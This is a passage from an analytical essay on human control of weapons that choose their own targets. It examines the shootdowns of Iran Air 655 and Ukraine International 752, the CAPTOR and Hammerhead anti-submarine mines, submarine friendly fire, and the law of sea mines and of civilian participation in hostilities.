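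Captain David Carlson of USS Sides had a less capable radar but correctly judged that the contact was an airliner. He saw a steady climb and no radar emissions typical of an F-14. He assumed that Vincennes had a better picture and did not pass on his assessment. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the contact "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". Aboard Vincennes, one officer jumped up and told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. As on USS Gettysburg 36 years later, the correct identification was available before the launch but did not change the captain's mind.

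Rogers also took the unanswered warnings as a sign of hostility. Snopes points out that the ship had called on military and civilian distress frequencies but not on the air traffic control frequencies that an airliner's crew would have been using. Fogarty found that the messages did not make clear which aircraft they meant, and that the pilots, busy with the climb and two sets of controllers, were probably not listening. Silence should therefore have been treated as weak evidence of hostility, because an airliner was also likely not to answer.

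### The inquiry and its critics

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended that no one be disciplined. Crist still sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for passing on reports without checking them. Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended withdrawing it, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, did so.

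Crist and Crowe also disagreed about the false reports that the airliner was descending. Crist thought the last of these reports might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably did not decide the matter, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading for the ship from a military airfield without answering. Crowe's judgement deserves some caution, because his first public account was wrong about the airliner's speed, height and route, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

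Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, saying it had started the gunfight and let an airliner take off into it. But ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, places the cruiser in Iranian territorial waters, where it was pursuing the gunboats. The ship's radio warnings had described its position as international waters. If ADST is right, the US Navy did more to bring the fight under the airway than Crowe acknowledged.

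The leaked findings mainly blamed the crew rather than the equipment, as Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported. Aegis recorded accurate data, but its designers had left altitude off the shared screens and had built an identification panel that did not follow its target. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at changing both. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays. The Navy later funded research on decision aids and training.

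### Forty-three seconds near Tehran

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops, in retaliation for the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The Revolutionary Guard, a military force separate from Iran's regular army, expected an American counterstrike and had deployed air-defence launchers around Tehran. One of them, a Russian-made Tor, stood near the departure route from the city's international airport. The Tor is a short-range system that carries its radars, missiles and crew of three or four on a single vehicle.

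Ukraine International 752, a Boeing 737, took off at 06:12 with 176 people aboard. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives the fullest timeline in English. The team of Canadian officials who wrote it had access to classified intelligence, but it relies on Iran's figures for the launches. The Tor operator began assessing the aircraft as a threat at 06:13:56. He tried to report it to a coordination centre 23 seconds later, got no answer, and fired after another 20 seconds. The missile exploded beside the aircraft at 06:14:56, and he fired again 13 seconds after that. The aircraft crashed at 06:18.

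Brig. Gen. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's missile and air-defence forces, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had 10 seconds to decide. By Iran's timeline, he had 43 seconds, and another 30 passed between the two launches. Missile experts told the Canadian team that an operator can stop guiding a Tor missile at any point before it reaches its target, so he could probably have saved the aircraft even after firing.

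The launcher's sense of north was wrong by 105 degrees. Such an error adds the same amount to the direction of everything on the screen:

displayed bearing = true bearing + 105°

With the launcher misaligned by 105 degrees, an aircraft to the southeast, at a bearing of 135 degrees, would appear at 240 degrees, roughly southwest, where Iraq lies. Its distance, speed and height would appear unchanged. The misalignment could therefore make a departing airliner seem to come from Iraq, but a climbing aircraft would still not look like a low, level cruise missile.

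Iran's accident investigators found in July 2020 that the operator could have recognised the aircraft as an airliner even though the misaligned system showed it coming from the wrong direction, Rappler reported. They also wrote that the misalignment "initiated a hazard chain", according to DW. The Canadian team is less consistent. It writes that a working Tor should let its operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, but later that the system cannot easily do this by itself. The Tor may not have been able to query the airliner either, because Russian identification equipment often uses a different radio band from civil transponders. Darkness would also have limited the launcher's camera.

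Iran's procedure required the coordination centre's approval before a launch, which was supposed to catch this kind of mistake. The centre's recordings contain no message from the operator. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was overloaded or jammed. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, but it could not confirm that the operator had tried to call.

### The Iranian and Canadian accounts

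Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. Its final report, in March 2021, blamed an air-defence unit that had mistaken the airliner for a "hostile target", according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. The Canadian team accepts that the operator probably misidentified the aircraft and fired without approval, and it found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. It objects that the Iranian investigators excluded the rest of the military's conduct from their investigation.

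The most important disagreement is over when the launcher was switched on. Iran says the crew moved it 100 metres at 04:54, which caused the misalignment, and kept it on standby until 06:07. Four airliners left the airport between 05:00 and 05:39. By Iran's account, flight 752 was the first departure the misaligned radar could have detected, so nobody had much chance to notice the fault. By the Canadian account, the launcher was probably running throughout. If so, its crew and their superiors would have seen four airliners appear from the wrong direction and had over an hour to work out why.

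The Canadian account is more convincing. A launcher on standby for more than an hour does not fit Hajizadeh's description of units at the highest level of alert, with "fingers … hovering over buttons", and a crew would not normally need to realign a Tor after such a short drive. But this is inference, because Iran has not released the launcher's recordings and workers had bulldozed the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, was also preparing to demand reparations. Some relatives did not want to leave the matter to governments, and the Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims (2023) published its own inquiry, which took more than 20 months.

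### Would more automation have helped?

The case for automation looks strongest on Vincennes, where Aegis displayed the height, speed and code of an airliner and the crew drew the wrong conclusion. In *What is Human in Judgment*, an experiment on how military cadets use algorithmic advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. They overstate what the system did when they write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected this under stress. Crowe wrote that the makers had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this judgement belonged to people. Even so, Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

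That supports automating the display of information, but it does not show that a computer in charge of firing would have spared the airliner. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. A computer applying those rules would probably have fired too. A rule protecting any climbing aircraft with a civil code on an airway would have spared the airliner, but Iranian military aircraft had sometimes used such codes and routes, so the rule would also have protected attackers who did the same. Whether to accept that risk is a policy choice that people would have had to make in advance.

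Automatic firing based on direction would have been worse for flight 752, because it would have used the same misaligned data and left no pause for a call. An automatic lock that blocked any launch until the coordination centre released it would have saved the aircraft. However, an enemy could then disarm the launcher by cutting its communications, and Iran expected an attack that might have begun that way.

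How sure a crew should be before firing depends on what else the target might be. Let h be the chance that it is hostile. With L, s and C as in the Phalanx formula (deaths from a successful attack, the chance that firing prevents them, and people aboard a harmless aircraft), firing saves more lives on average when

h > C / (C + s × L)

Suppose an attack would kill 37 sailors, as on Stark, and firing always prevents it. If the aircraft is either hostile or a friendly jet with a crew of two, firing minimises expected deaths when the probability that it is hostile exceeds 5%. If the alternative is an airliner with 290 people aboard, that probability has to exceed 89%. A captain may reasonably give more weight to his own sailors than this, but the two thresholds are so far apart that the same habits cannot suit both situations.

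Rogers may well have believed he was past 89%. He was confident partly because several people agreed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently. The Tor operator had one display and no second opinion. In both cases, an independent check would have helped more than a faster decision.

### The job the crews had

Much of what went wrong on Vincennes came from how the crew's roles were set up. Rogers had to judge an air threat while directing a gunfight and commanding two other warships and a helicopter. His air-warfare adviser also had to act as the ship's radio link to headquarters. The officer in Rogers's chosen team who would normally have double-checked the reports was inexperienced, and the petty officer who was sure he saw an F-14 took the lead instead.

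Bode and Watts include both shootdowns among their cases, but their description of operators as passive supervisors suits the Patriot crews better than these two crews, who classified the target themselves and chose to fire. Rogers's team had too many tasks. The Tor crew lacked information, and its operator apparently did not know that an airliner was taking off, so Bode and Watts's condition that operators need an adequate picture of the situation fits better.

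System design does not excuse all of the crews' errors. The air-warfare officer on the Vincennes had the airliner's correct height in front of him. The captain of the Sides reached the right conclusion with worse equipment, although he was not in a gunfight. The Tor operator fired without the required approval, and the Canadian team had information suggesting that he may have been an instructor on the system.

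### Closing the airspace or sharing flight data

Stopping departures from Tehran after Iran's missile attack would have been the safest measure for flight 752, and a simple one. It would have delayed flights by some hours but left no civilian aircraft on that route, whatever the state of the launcher. The US aviation regulator barred American carriers from Iranian airspace at 03:40, two and a half hours before take-off, but its notice did not go to Ukraine.

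Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentification as very high for flights crossing the Iraqi border and low for departures from Tehran. Controllers emptied four airways in the west from about 05:15, but Iran published no notice of this until after the crash. Iran said it would have halted departures in a conflict, although Hajizadeh described that morning as a "war situation". Iran's investigators criticised the airline for not following events on social media, but conceded that no other airline leaving the airport that day had restricted its flights.

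The only protection for departing flights was that the military had to approve each engine start. Flight 752 got its clearance at 05:55, almost 20 minutes before the first launch, so someone in the military knew about it. The Canadian team found no evidence that this information reached the launcher crew. If the crew had known when and where each airliner was taking off, it might have identified Flight 752, and it could also have noticed that the tracks on its screen came from the wrong direction.

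In 1988, no single authority could protect airliners over the Gulf in this way. Only Iran could have held the flight on the ground, and only if someone had told the airport's controllers about the fighting. The US Navy could have kept the cruiser farther from the airway; the ship was about a mile from its centreline when Rogers fired. The Navy had given its ships a timetable of Iranian civil flights only five days earlier, but the timetable was a poor guide because the flight left 27 minutes late. Live contact with air traffic control would have been better, but the ships had too few suitable radios to talk to controllers and monitor the civil distress frequency at the same time.

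Radio warnings could themselves be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways flight obeyed an instruction from the frigate USS Halyburton to turn and nearly collided with another airliner. Fogarty proposed that airliners climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, and that US ships presume any aircraft above that height harmless. This would have set a clear, checkable limit on the target class. Iran Air 655 was cleared only to 14,000 feet on its 123-mile route, so Iran Air would have had to change how it flew.

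By 2020 governments had better guidance. The UN's civil aviation agency had advised them on military hazards after Iran Air 655. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Dutch investigators urged them to close dangerous airspace and warn airlines early. Such advice only works if the government that knows about a danger acts on it, and that government may want to keep its plans secret. Iran may have left its airspace open before 02:00 to avoid alerting the Americans, but secrecy cannot explain why the airspace stayed open for the next four hours, because an Iranian news agency had announced the attack by 02:27.

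## Anti-submarine weapons: mines and torpedoes that choose their own target

A weapon that attacks only submerged submarines should put few civilians at risk, even if nobody approves the shot, because almost no civilians travel under water. Missile crews, by contrast, watch airspace that airliners also use. In 1979, a year before Phalanx entered service, the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine that could detect a submarine and launch a torpedo at it with no crew present. CAPTOR has attracted far less controversy than weapons with more human supervision.

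### Finding a submarine by sound

Sea water absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance, so navies search for submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's propeller, pumps and engines. It gives the direction of the noise and some clues about the type of vessel, but it does not directly give the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. Sound travels through the sea at about 1,500 metres a second, so

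distance = 1,500 × t / 2

where t is the number of seconds between pulse and echo. An echo after four seconds comes from something 3 km away, which may be a submarine, a wreck or a whale. The pulse also alerts a submarine's crew that somebody is looking for them.

The US Navy's heavy torpedo, the Mk 48, uses active and passive sonar to detect, classify and intercept a target, according to Lockheed Martin's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* (2025). Operators on the submarine can steer it through a trailing wire. If the wire breaks, the torpedo homes in by itself and they can no longer correct the attack. Harper, a US Navy officer, reports in *Submarine Operations During the Falklands War* (1994) that this wire broke soon after launch on every torpedo the Argentine submarine San Luis fired in the 1982 war between Britain and Argentina.

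The lighter torpedoes that aircraft drop have no guidance wire. The crew of a patrol aircraft decide that a contact is a submarine and choose where to drop the torpedo, which then searches for the target. The Aviationist (2026) reported that the maker of the newest American version, the Mk 54 Mod 2, describes it as able to track, classify and attack underwater targets. The crew approve an attack on their contact, but nobody approves the echo that the torpedo follows.

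### How CAPTOR worked

CAPTOR mines, short for "encapsulated torpedo", could also find a contact without an aircrew. An aircraft, ship or submarine laid a line of them across deep water as a barrier. According to the defence reference service Military Periscope, each mine's anchor sank to the seabed and a capsule floated above it at a preset depth. The capsule held a torpedo, a "threat analyser" and a library of acoustic signatures.

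After an arming delay, the mine's passive sonar detected the noise of passing vessels. The VP-4 Association, a group connected with a US Navy patrol squadron, writes that the mine ignored surface craft and friendly submarines, and that its torpedo attacked only submerged targets. A US Navy training slide, the Federation of American Scientists' *Propelled Warhead*, lists CAPTOR among mines that detect a target passively and then locate it with active sonar. In *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system*, a patent for a mine of this type, the active pulse comes earlier and helps classify the target before the capsule opens.

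The capsule then released a Mk 46 torpedo, which homed on the submarine and exploded against its hull. The torpedo could run for 8,000 yards (7.3 km) at 28 knots or more, so a chase could last at most about eight and a half minutes.

No human was in the loop when such a mine attacked, and nobody updates its signatures after laying it, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. People exercised all their control beforehand, choosing the signatures, place, depth and delay perhaps weeks before a submarine arrived.

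### Half an hour to decide and no way to ask

People hunting a submarine have much longer to respond than a ship's crew facing a missile. Suppose a mine can detect a submarine 3 km away, and one passes directly over it at 6 knots, or about 3 metres a second. The submarine stays within detection range for 6,000 m / 3 m/s = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, and a torpedo launched at the end of that time could still catch it.

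The difficulty is getting the question to a person and the answer back. Radio at extremely low frequencies can reach a submerged vessel from the shore, but it carries only a few characters of text a minute. Turner (2021), in *Uncrewed Subsurface Vessels*, a student paper from the Canadian Forces College, treats this limit as one of the main reasons underwater vehicles have to operate independently. At five characters a minute, the order "do not fire" would take just over two minutes, well within the 33-minute window. But the supervisor first needs evidence to judge, and a 100-kilobyte sonar recording would take two weeks to send, even if the mine could transmit at the same rate.

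The time it takes to send a report and receive a reply is therefore subtracted from the decision window described in the first section. If the mine cannot report, the window is zero however slowly the submarine moves.

A cable or a buoy with an aerial would carry more data, but an enemy might find it. UNIDIR distinguishes between whether a navy can communicate with a weapon and whether it wants to. Silence hides the weapon and leaves an enemy no link to jam or take over, but it also prevents the navy from updating the weapon's orders, checking that it works or calling off an attack. The choice to leave the attack to a machine therefore comes partly from the physics of sea water and partly from the wish to stay hidden. A navy guarding its own harbour could run a cable from each mine to the shore and have an operator approve every launch. The case for attacking without approval is stronger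 for a secret barrier far from home.

*When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) examines a compromise in which the machine refers the decision to a supervisor only when the risk of hitting the wrong target passes a set threshold. Sparrow is a philosopher who helped found a campaign against killer robots, and Lucas is an ethicist who taught at the US Naval Academy. They point out that the machine would still have to estimate how likely it was to be wrong, which may be no easier than identifying the target. It would also need a robust link to the supervisor, with the same danger of giving away its position. They expect the compromise to work against an enemy who cannot attack communications, but not as a lasting solution.

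### Few civilians under water

Sparrow and Lucas also give the best argument for these weapons. Few civilian submarines are comparable to military ones in size or sound, and those that are mostly work around oil rigs and undersea cables. Sonar distinguishes military from civilian vessels better than cameras and radar distinguish targets on land, where a weapon might have to judge who is a fighter. They conclude that if robots ever become able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, it will be at sea.

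The number of civilian non-targets in the formula for expected wrongful engagements is close to zero, because nobody lives where the weapon explodes and a planner can keep the barrier away from rigs. Turner goes further and argues that programmers can build the legal rules into the weapon, and that it will not fire out of fear or under pressure from a superior.

Sparrow and Lucas note that CAPTOR had been in use since 1979 without significant international protest or, to date, any noncombatant casualties. This is weak evidence that the weapon is reliable, because navies have fought very few submarine battles since 1945 and it has hardly had a chance to make a mistake.

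### Whales, wrecks and seagulls

The Falklands War showed how often sonar crews mistake other things for submarines. Argentina had only one modern submarine on patrol, San Luis. By Harper's count, the British had 12 surface ships, six submarines and more than 25 helicopters to counter the Argentine submarines. The retired Italian submarine commander Palombella (2025) writes in *Shallow Waters, Big Lessons* that British crews fired at whales, wrecks and even flocks of seagulls. The captain of the frigate HMS Brilliant later recalled his "total frustration".

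On 1 May 1982, San Luis fired at British warships and missed. The British hunted her for about 20 hours with dozens of depth charges and several torpedoes, many of them aimed at false contacts. According to Palombella, she spent part of this time on the seabed at a depth of about 70 metres, where the irregular bottom and the noise of the sea hid her. Shallow water full of wrecks and kelp produces misleading echoes and masks the sound of quiet engines. Harper quotes an assessment that the British used most of their anti-submarine ordnance on suspected contacts, most of which were false.

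San Luis's crew may have made the same mistake. On 8 May they fired an anti-submarine torpedo at what they took for a submarine and heard an explosion 12 minutes later. Britain reported no submarine lost, and Harper suggests the torpedo may have hit the seabed.

There is no sign that any of these false contacts killed a civilian. Baird Maritime's review of a book on the campaign complains mainly of dead whales, ruined shoals of fish and wasted weapons. False contacts still weaken the claim that a submarine has a distinctive signature, because a weapon can mistake whales and wrecks, as well as the few civilian submarines, for its target class. As an illustration, if 200 whales passed a barrier for every enemy submarine and the software mistook one whale in 100 for a submarine, two-thirds of its launches would be at whales.

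People approved the British attacks, with time to think and advice from experienced sonar operators, but this did not filter out the errors. That was largely because losing an aircraft carrier could have ended the campaign, while wasting a depth charge mattered little. By contrast, the designers of a mine like CAPTOR have reason to demand strong evidence before a launch, because each mine holds one torpedo and firing it at a whale leaves a gap in the barrier. The drawback is that this caution can let a quiet submarine through.

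### USS Seawolf and the friendly submarine problem

Friendly submarines are hard to tell from enemy ones when submerged, because they avoid making noise that would identify them. On 3 October 1944, the American submarine USS Seawolf was carrying stores and soldiers to the Philippines. At 07:56 she exchanged radar recognition signals with another American submarine. Shortly afterwards, a Japanese submarine torpedoed the escort ship USS Shelton, and USS Rowell and two aircraft began searching for the attacker.

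One of the aircraft saw a submarine diving and dropped two bombs, although the submarine was in a safety zone for American submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Seawolf I (SS-197)*. The pilot marked the spot with dye, and Rowell's crew found the submarine by sonar and attacked with hedgehogs, small bombs that a ship fires ahead of itself. The submarine sent long dashes and dots, but the crew reported that these did not resemble the recognition signals in use. After further attacks, debris and a large air bubble came up.

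Commanders asked the four friendly submarines in the area for their positions, and all but Seawolf answered. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Seawolf (SS 197)* calls it only "possible" that friendly forces sank her, and mentions an accident or an unrecorded enemy attack as alternatives. The circumstantial evidence for friendly fire is fairly strong, because the Japanese submarine that had hit Shelton returned home and Japanese records list no attack that could explain the loss.

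If Rowell did sink Seawolf, the zone failed because the people hunting there did not apply it. Rowell's crew did not know that a friendly submarine was nearby, but the strange signals were a warning, and the crew had the authority to stop. A machine with an accurate library of American engine noises might have done better, but such a library has to be kept up to date. Argentina's submarine Salta came out of a hurried refit in 1982 so noisy that the navy sent her back for repairs, and a mine that relied on her old signature might not have recognised her.

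During the Falklands War, British commanders disagreed about how to keep their submarines from attacking each other. Rear Adm. Sandy Woodward, who led the task group, wanted them to roam freely in search of Argentine ships and proposed forbidding them to fire at any submerged contact. Headquarters in Britain instead gave each submarine its own patrol area, as the navy had practised in the North Atlantic. Woodward's plan limited what the submarines could attack, while the patrol areas limited where each one operated, so that any other submarine it met there was unlikely to be British.

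Both methods restrict what submarines can do. A submarine under Woodward's rule could not have attacked an Argentine submarine that it met, and one in a fixed area could not follow a target across the boundary. Only the patrol areas would suit an anti-submarine mine, because it is designed to fire at submerged contacts. The mine's owner has to keep friendly submarines out of the area for as long as the mine is active, and tell every allied navy that might send one there.

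### Neutral submarines

The first of Sparrow and Lucas's four hard cases is the warship of a country that is not in the war. A weapon may correctly identify a target as a warship and still attack the wrong navy. The problem is serious under water because many countries buy the same submarines. Argentina's Salta and San Luis were German-built Type 209s, which Harper calls Germany's most successful export design. Argentina's other operational submarine, Santa Fe, had served in the US Navy as USS Catfish. A weapon that uses a signature library can identify a submarine's machinery but may not identify the country that owns it.

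Sparrow and Lucas suggest that a person would look at where the vessel had been and how it was behaving. A simple substitute for that judgment is to let the weapon attack only vessels that are firing, but they concede that this would make it much less useful for closing off an area. An anti-submarine barrier under that rule would do nothing until an enemy submarine attacked.

A depth limit offers neutral submarines some protection. Because CAPTOR ignored surface craft, a neutral submarine could in principle pass safely on the surface, as the law of the sea already requires in another country's territorial waters. Surfacing could also be a way to surrender. But the neutral captain has to know the barrier is there, and a navy that announces it loses much of the surprise.

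UNIDIR questions whether the sea is "uncluttered". Most of it is empty, but navies fight over crowded parts, such as the Red Sea and the waters around disputed islands in the South China Sea. Companies and scientists are also using more uncrewed underwater vehicles for surveys, inspections and repairs. Sinking one would destroy property rather than kill people, although the launch would use up the mine's only torpedo. The larger danger is sinking a neutral country's submarine, which could bring that country into the war.

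### Ships above, reactors and cables below

A torpedo that loses its target may hit another ship. When the British submarine HMS Conqueror sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano, it fired three old torpedoes that ran straight. Two hit the cruiser, and the third struck an escorting ship without exploding. That escort was also an Argentine warship, but it would be much worse if a homing torpedo followed the noise of a passing ferry and hit civilians.

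Designers can keep a torpedo from hitting surface ships by setting a ceiling, a depth above which it will not go. The torpedo only has to measure its own depth, which is far easier than recognising a vessel by sound. A ceiling of 30 metres would keep it below the keel of nearly any ship, but would also protect a submarine that came up to use its periscope. CAPTOR's restriction to submerged targets similarly helps protect ships.

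An attack on a nuclear-powered submarine could also leave a damaged reactor on the seabed. The contact that San Luis fired at on 8 May was probably false, but the British submarines around the islands at that time were all nuclear-powered. Sparrow and Lucas argue that environmental damage at sea is especially hard for a computer to weigh, because currents spread debris in complicated ways and people disagree about what a reef or a fishing ground is worth. The people who lay the mine would have to weigh that damage in advance. They could leave nuclear-powered submarines out of the signature library, but those are often the ones a navy most wants to stop.

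Cables are easier to protect because planners know where they run. CAPTOR's torpedo carried only 44.5 kg of explosive and usually had to hit something to explode. The main risk to a cable is a torpedo that runs into the seabed, as one fired by San Luis may have done. Placing a barrier several kilometres from cables and rigs reduces this risk and avoids most of the places where civilian submersibles work.

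### What the law says about mines

The main treaty on sea mines, the Hague Convention of 1907, was written when mines exploded on contact with a ship. It bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. It also bans moored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose, and torpedoes that stay live after missing. Countries that lay moored contact mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping, and announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

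The rules on contact mines do not literally cover CAPTOR, because it detected submarines by sound at a distance, but the rule on torpedoes applies once the torpedo leaves the capsule. UNIDIR contrasts the tight regulation of simple contact mines with the lack of concern about CAPTOR, and asks whether people worried less because it stayed in one place.

Lawyers have tried to fill the gaps with manuals that restate the law but are not binding, including the San Remo Manual of 1994 and the Newport Manual, which scholars at the US Naval War College published in 2023. The San Remo Manual, as Sparrow and Lucas quote it, requires an attacker to take "all feasible measures" to find out whether anything other than a military target is present. A mine's owner can meet such a requirement by surveying the area and announcing the danger, but only before laying the mine.

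Mobility makes the legal question harder. Sparrow and Lucas raise the argument that an armed uncrewed submarine is a sophisticated drifting mine, and that the 1907 ban on drifting mines should cover it too. The ban was a response to the threat these mines posed to everyone's freedom to use the sea, regardless of how likely a mine was to hit any particular ship. An armed submarine that roamed the ocean for months could pose the same threat even if it was very accurate, because merchant crews might be too afraid to sail.

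CAPTOR's quiet reception does not settle whether such weapons are acceptable. Sparrow and Lucas give three reasons why the public accepted it: it was fixed, it threatened only submarines, and it had not yet killed any civilians. They still expect governments to permit armed uncrewed submarines eventually, as happened with crewed ones. This prediction is plausible, but it rests on the weapons' military value and is little evidence that they are safe.

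Sparrow and Lucas also ask whether an uncrewed submarine is a weapon or a vessel. An officer who fires a torpedo at a ship that surrenders a moment later has committed no crime, but a vessel that attacks after a surrender has broken the law. An uncrewed submarine that counts as a vessel would therefore have to be able to recognise a surrender. It might also need to help survivors, perhaps by releasing a life raft or a beacon. The argument for treating the machine as a weapon weakens as the time between deployment and attack grows, and Sparrow and Lucas find a gap of days harder to accept than one of hours.

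Having no crew may also call for more caution. By the threshold formula in the section on airliners, the fewer people an attack would kill (L), the surer a crew must be before firing. If the attack threatens only an uncrewed submarine, L is zero and the threshold is 100%. Turner makes the same point with an uncrewed submarine that could sacrifice itself rather than fire on an armed ship with civilians aboard. Sparrow and Lucas consider requiring such machines to use active sonar, launch sensor buoys, surface for a better look or wait for human permission, since none of these would endanger a crew.

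Their counterargument is that friendly ships may depend on the machine. If it guards a convoy, its loss could lead to many deaths, so L is no longer zero. This seems right for a barrier that protects a fleet, but it is a weak argument for a patrol vehicle that is only gathering information and could leave.

### How a permitted target class widens

Anti-submarine mines are reassuring mostly because they are meant to attack only submarines, but governments have abandoned limits like this before. At the start of the First World War, "cruiser rules" required a submarine to stop and search a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone and began sinking Allied merchant ships without warning. In May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,100 civilians. *Navigating the Minefield*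 (Bell, 2025), a paper by a US Army colonel, uses this history as a warning about autonomous weapons.

Germany cut back unrestricted submarine warfare after protests and resumed it in 1917. Treaties between the wars were meant to restore the cruiser rules, but in the Second World War the United States, which had supported those rules, waged its own unrestricted submarine campaign against Japan. Bell concludes that governments under pressure drop vague restrictions, and that rules for autonomous weapons need precise conditions. Bell would allow limited autonomous attacks where communications fail, but only under strict instructions that people have programmed beforehand.

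Human captains carried out both campaigns on orders from their governments. The history shows that the target class depends on policy, and that more human control over each attack does not keep the policy narrow. It does not show that autonomy widens the target class.

The British rules in the Falklands also widened, and much faster. Harper lists the changes, of which these affected whom British forces could attack at sea:

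| Date in 1982 | Permitted targets |
|---|---|
| 12 April | Argentine naval ships within 200 nautical miles of the islands |
| 23 April | Any force that the British believed to be a threat |
| 29 April | Any vessel shadowing the task force |
| 2 May | For submarines, any Argentine warship |
| 7 May | Argentine ships anywhere more than 12 miles from Argentina's coast |
| 12 May | Merchant and fishing vessels that were resupplying the islands |

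A mine laid on 12 April would have kept following that day's rules. Because communication with a mine in the water is poor, a commander cannot widen its target class, or narrow it when the fighting stops. The arming and disarming times that people set beforehand therefore matter a great deal. Sparrow and Lucas argue that autonomous weapons at sea must reliably make themselves harmless on instruction or after a set period. Of these two methods, only the set period works without a communications link.

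### What navies are building

The US Navy is now developing CAPTOR's successor, Hammerhead, which holds a modified Mk 54 torpedo in a moored capsule. General Dynamics won the first contract in September 2021 and is due to finish the latest order by January 2027, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026). Naval Today's *US Navy ups Hammerhead anti-submarine mine order to enhance undersea warfare* (2026) reports that the original contract, which covers design, testing and prototypes, could grow to more than $275.6 million.

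Other systems under development in the United States differ in whether they carry a weapon:

| System | What it is | Weapon against submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Hammerhead | Moored mine, in prototype production | Mk 54 torpedo |
| Orca | Very large uncrewed submarine | Could lay Hammerhead mines, and may get an armed payload called Hunter |
| Liberator | Project to launch torpedoes from uncrewed surface vessels | Mk 48 torpedo |
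| Lamprey | Uncrewed submersible that can ride on a host ship | Carries varied payloads |
| MQ-9B SeaGuardian | Uncrewed patrol aircraft with new submarine-hunting equipment | None |

Military Periscope, the source for the Hammerhead entry under Orca, describes the mine as built for that submarine to lay secretly. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Pairs Heavyweight Torpedo with USV in a New Program Effort* covers Liberator and Hunter, and reports that Hunter may also use the Mk 48. Lockheed Martin put Lamprey into a US seabed warfare exercise to show that one vehicle could survey an area, disrupt an enemy and deliver payloads without satellite navigation (*What’s Next for LampreyMMAUV™?*, 2026). Palombella also lists two other uncrewed submarines, Israel's BlueWhale and the American Manta Ray, as suited to long patrols at chokepoints.

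Human approval is easiest to keep on the surface and in the air. A SeaGuardian can find a submarine, but a crewed aircraft or ship still has to release the torpedo. An uncrewed boat with Liberator's torpedoes can stay in radio contact, so an operator could approve each launch unless an enemy jammed the link. Sea Hunter, an older American vessel that DARPA designed to follow quiet diesel submarines for months, worked within similar limits. UNIDIR pointed out in 2015 that US policy allowed semi-autonomous weapons to engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

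Hammerhead's onboard processor determines whether a contact is hostile, and the published description includes no step at which a person approves the launch. In practice, the commander who orders the minefield authorises every attack in it. Because Hammerhead is classed as a mine, it also falls outside the Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the department's main policy on human judgement over them.

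Scott, in *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine*, describes the new mine as a deeper-water complement to existing shallow-water mines. Military & Aerospace Electronics expects the Navy to use it near coasts and in narrow waterways rather than in the open ocean. Many of these waters are noisy and full of neutral traffic, so false contacts and mistakes about a vessel's nationality would be more likely there than in CAPTOR's deep barriers.

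Hammerhead has a communications module that can receive updates and transmit the weapon's status, which could give people more control. If the link works, a commander could disarm the barrier at a ceasefire or add the signature of an allied submarine that arrived late. The commander could also use it to add new kinds of target.

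## Counterinsurgency: targets defined by what people do

In a counterinsurgency, an army fights armed groups that live among the population and often wear no uniform. A guerrilla who puts down a rifle and returns to farming looks like any other farmer, and may legally be a civilian again. A submarine, by contrast, remains a submarine whatever its crew are doing, although sonar crews hunting submarines have attacked whales. A weapon that defended a base or a convoy in a counterinsurgency by attacking people would have to recognise what they were doing and for which side, because their shape, speed and sound would not set them apart.

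### When a civilian becomes a lawful target

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. The treaties do not define direct participation. *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets three tests, all of which an act must meet. The act must be likely to hamper a party's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy property that the law protects. It must cause that harm in one step, or be an integral part of an operation that does. And it must be designed to help one party to the conflict by harming another.

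The guidance draws some fine lines:

| Direct participation | Not direct participation |
|---|---|
| Planting a roadside bomb | Assembling and storing one in a workshop |
| Driving ammunition to a firing position at the front | Driving ammunition from a factory to a port |
| Blocking a road so that insurgents can withdraw | Blocking the same road while fleeing the fighting |
| Shooting at soldiers to support the insurgents | Shooting at soldiers who are looting or murdering, in self-defence |

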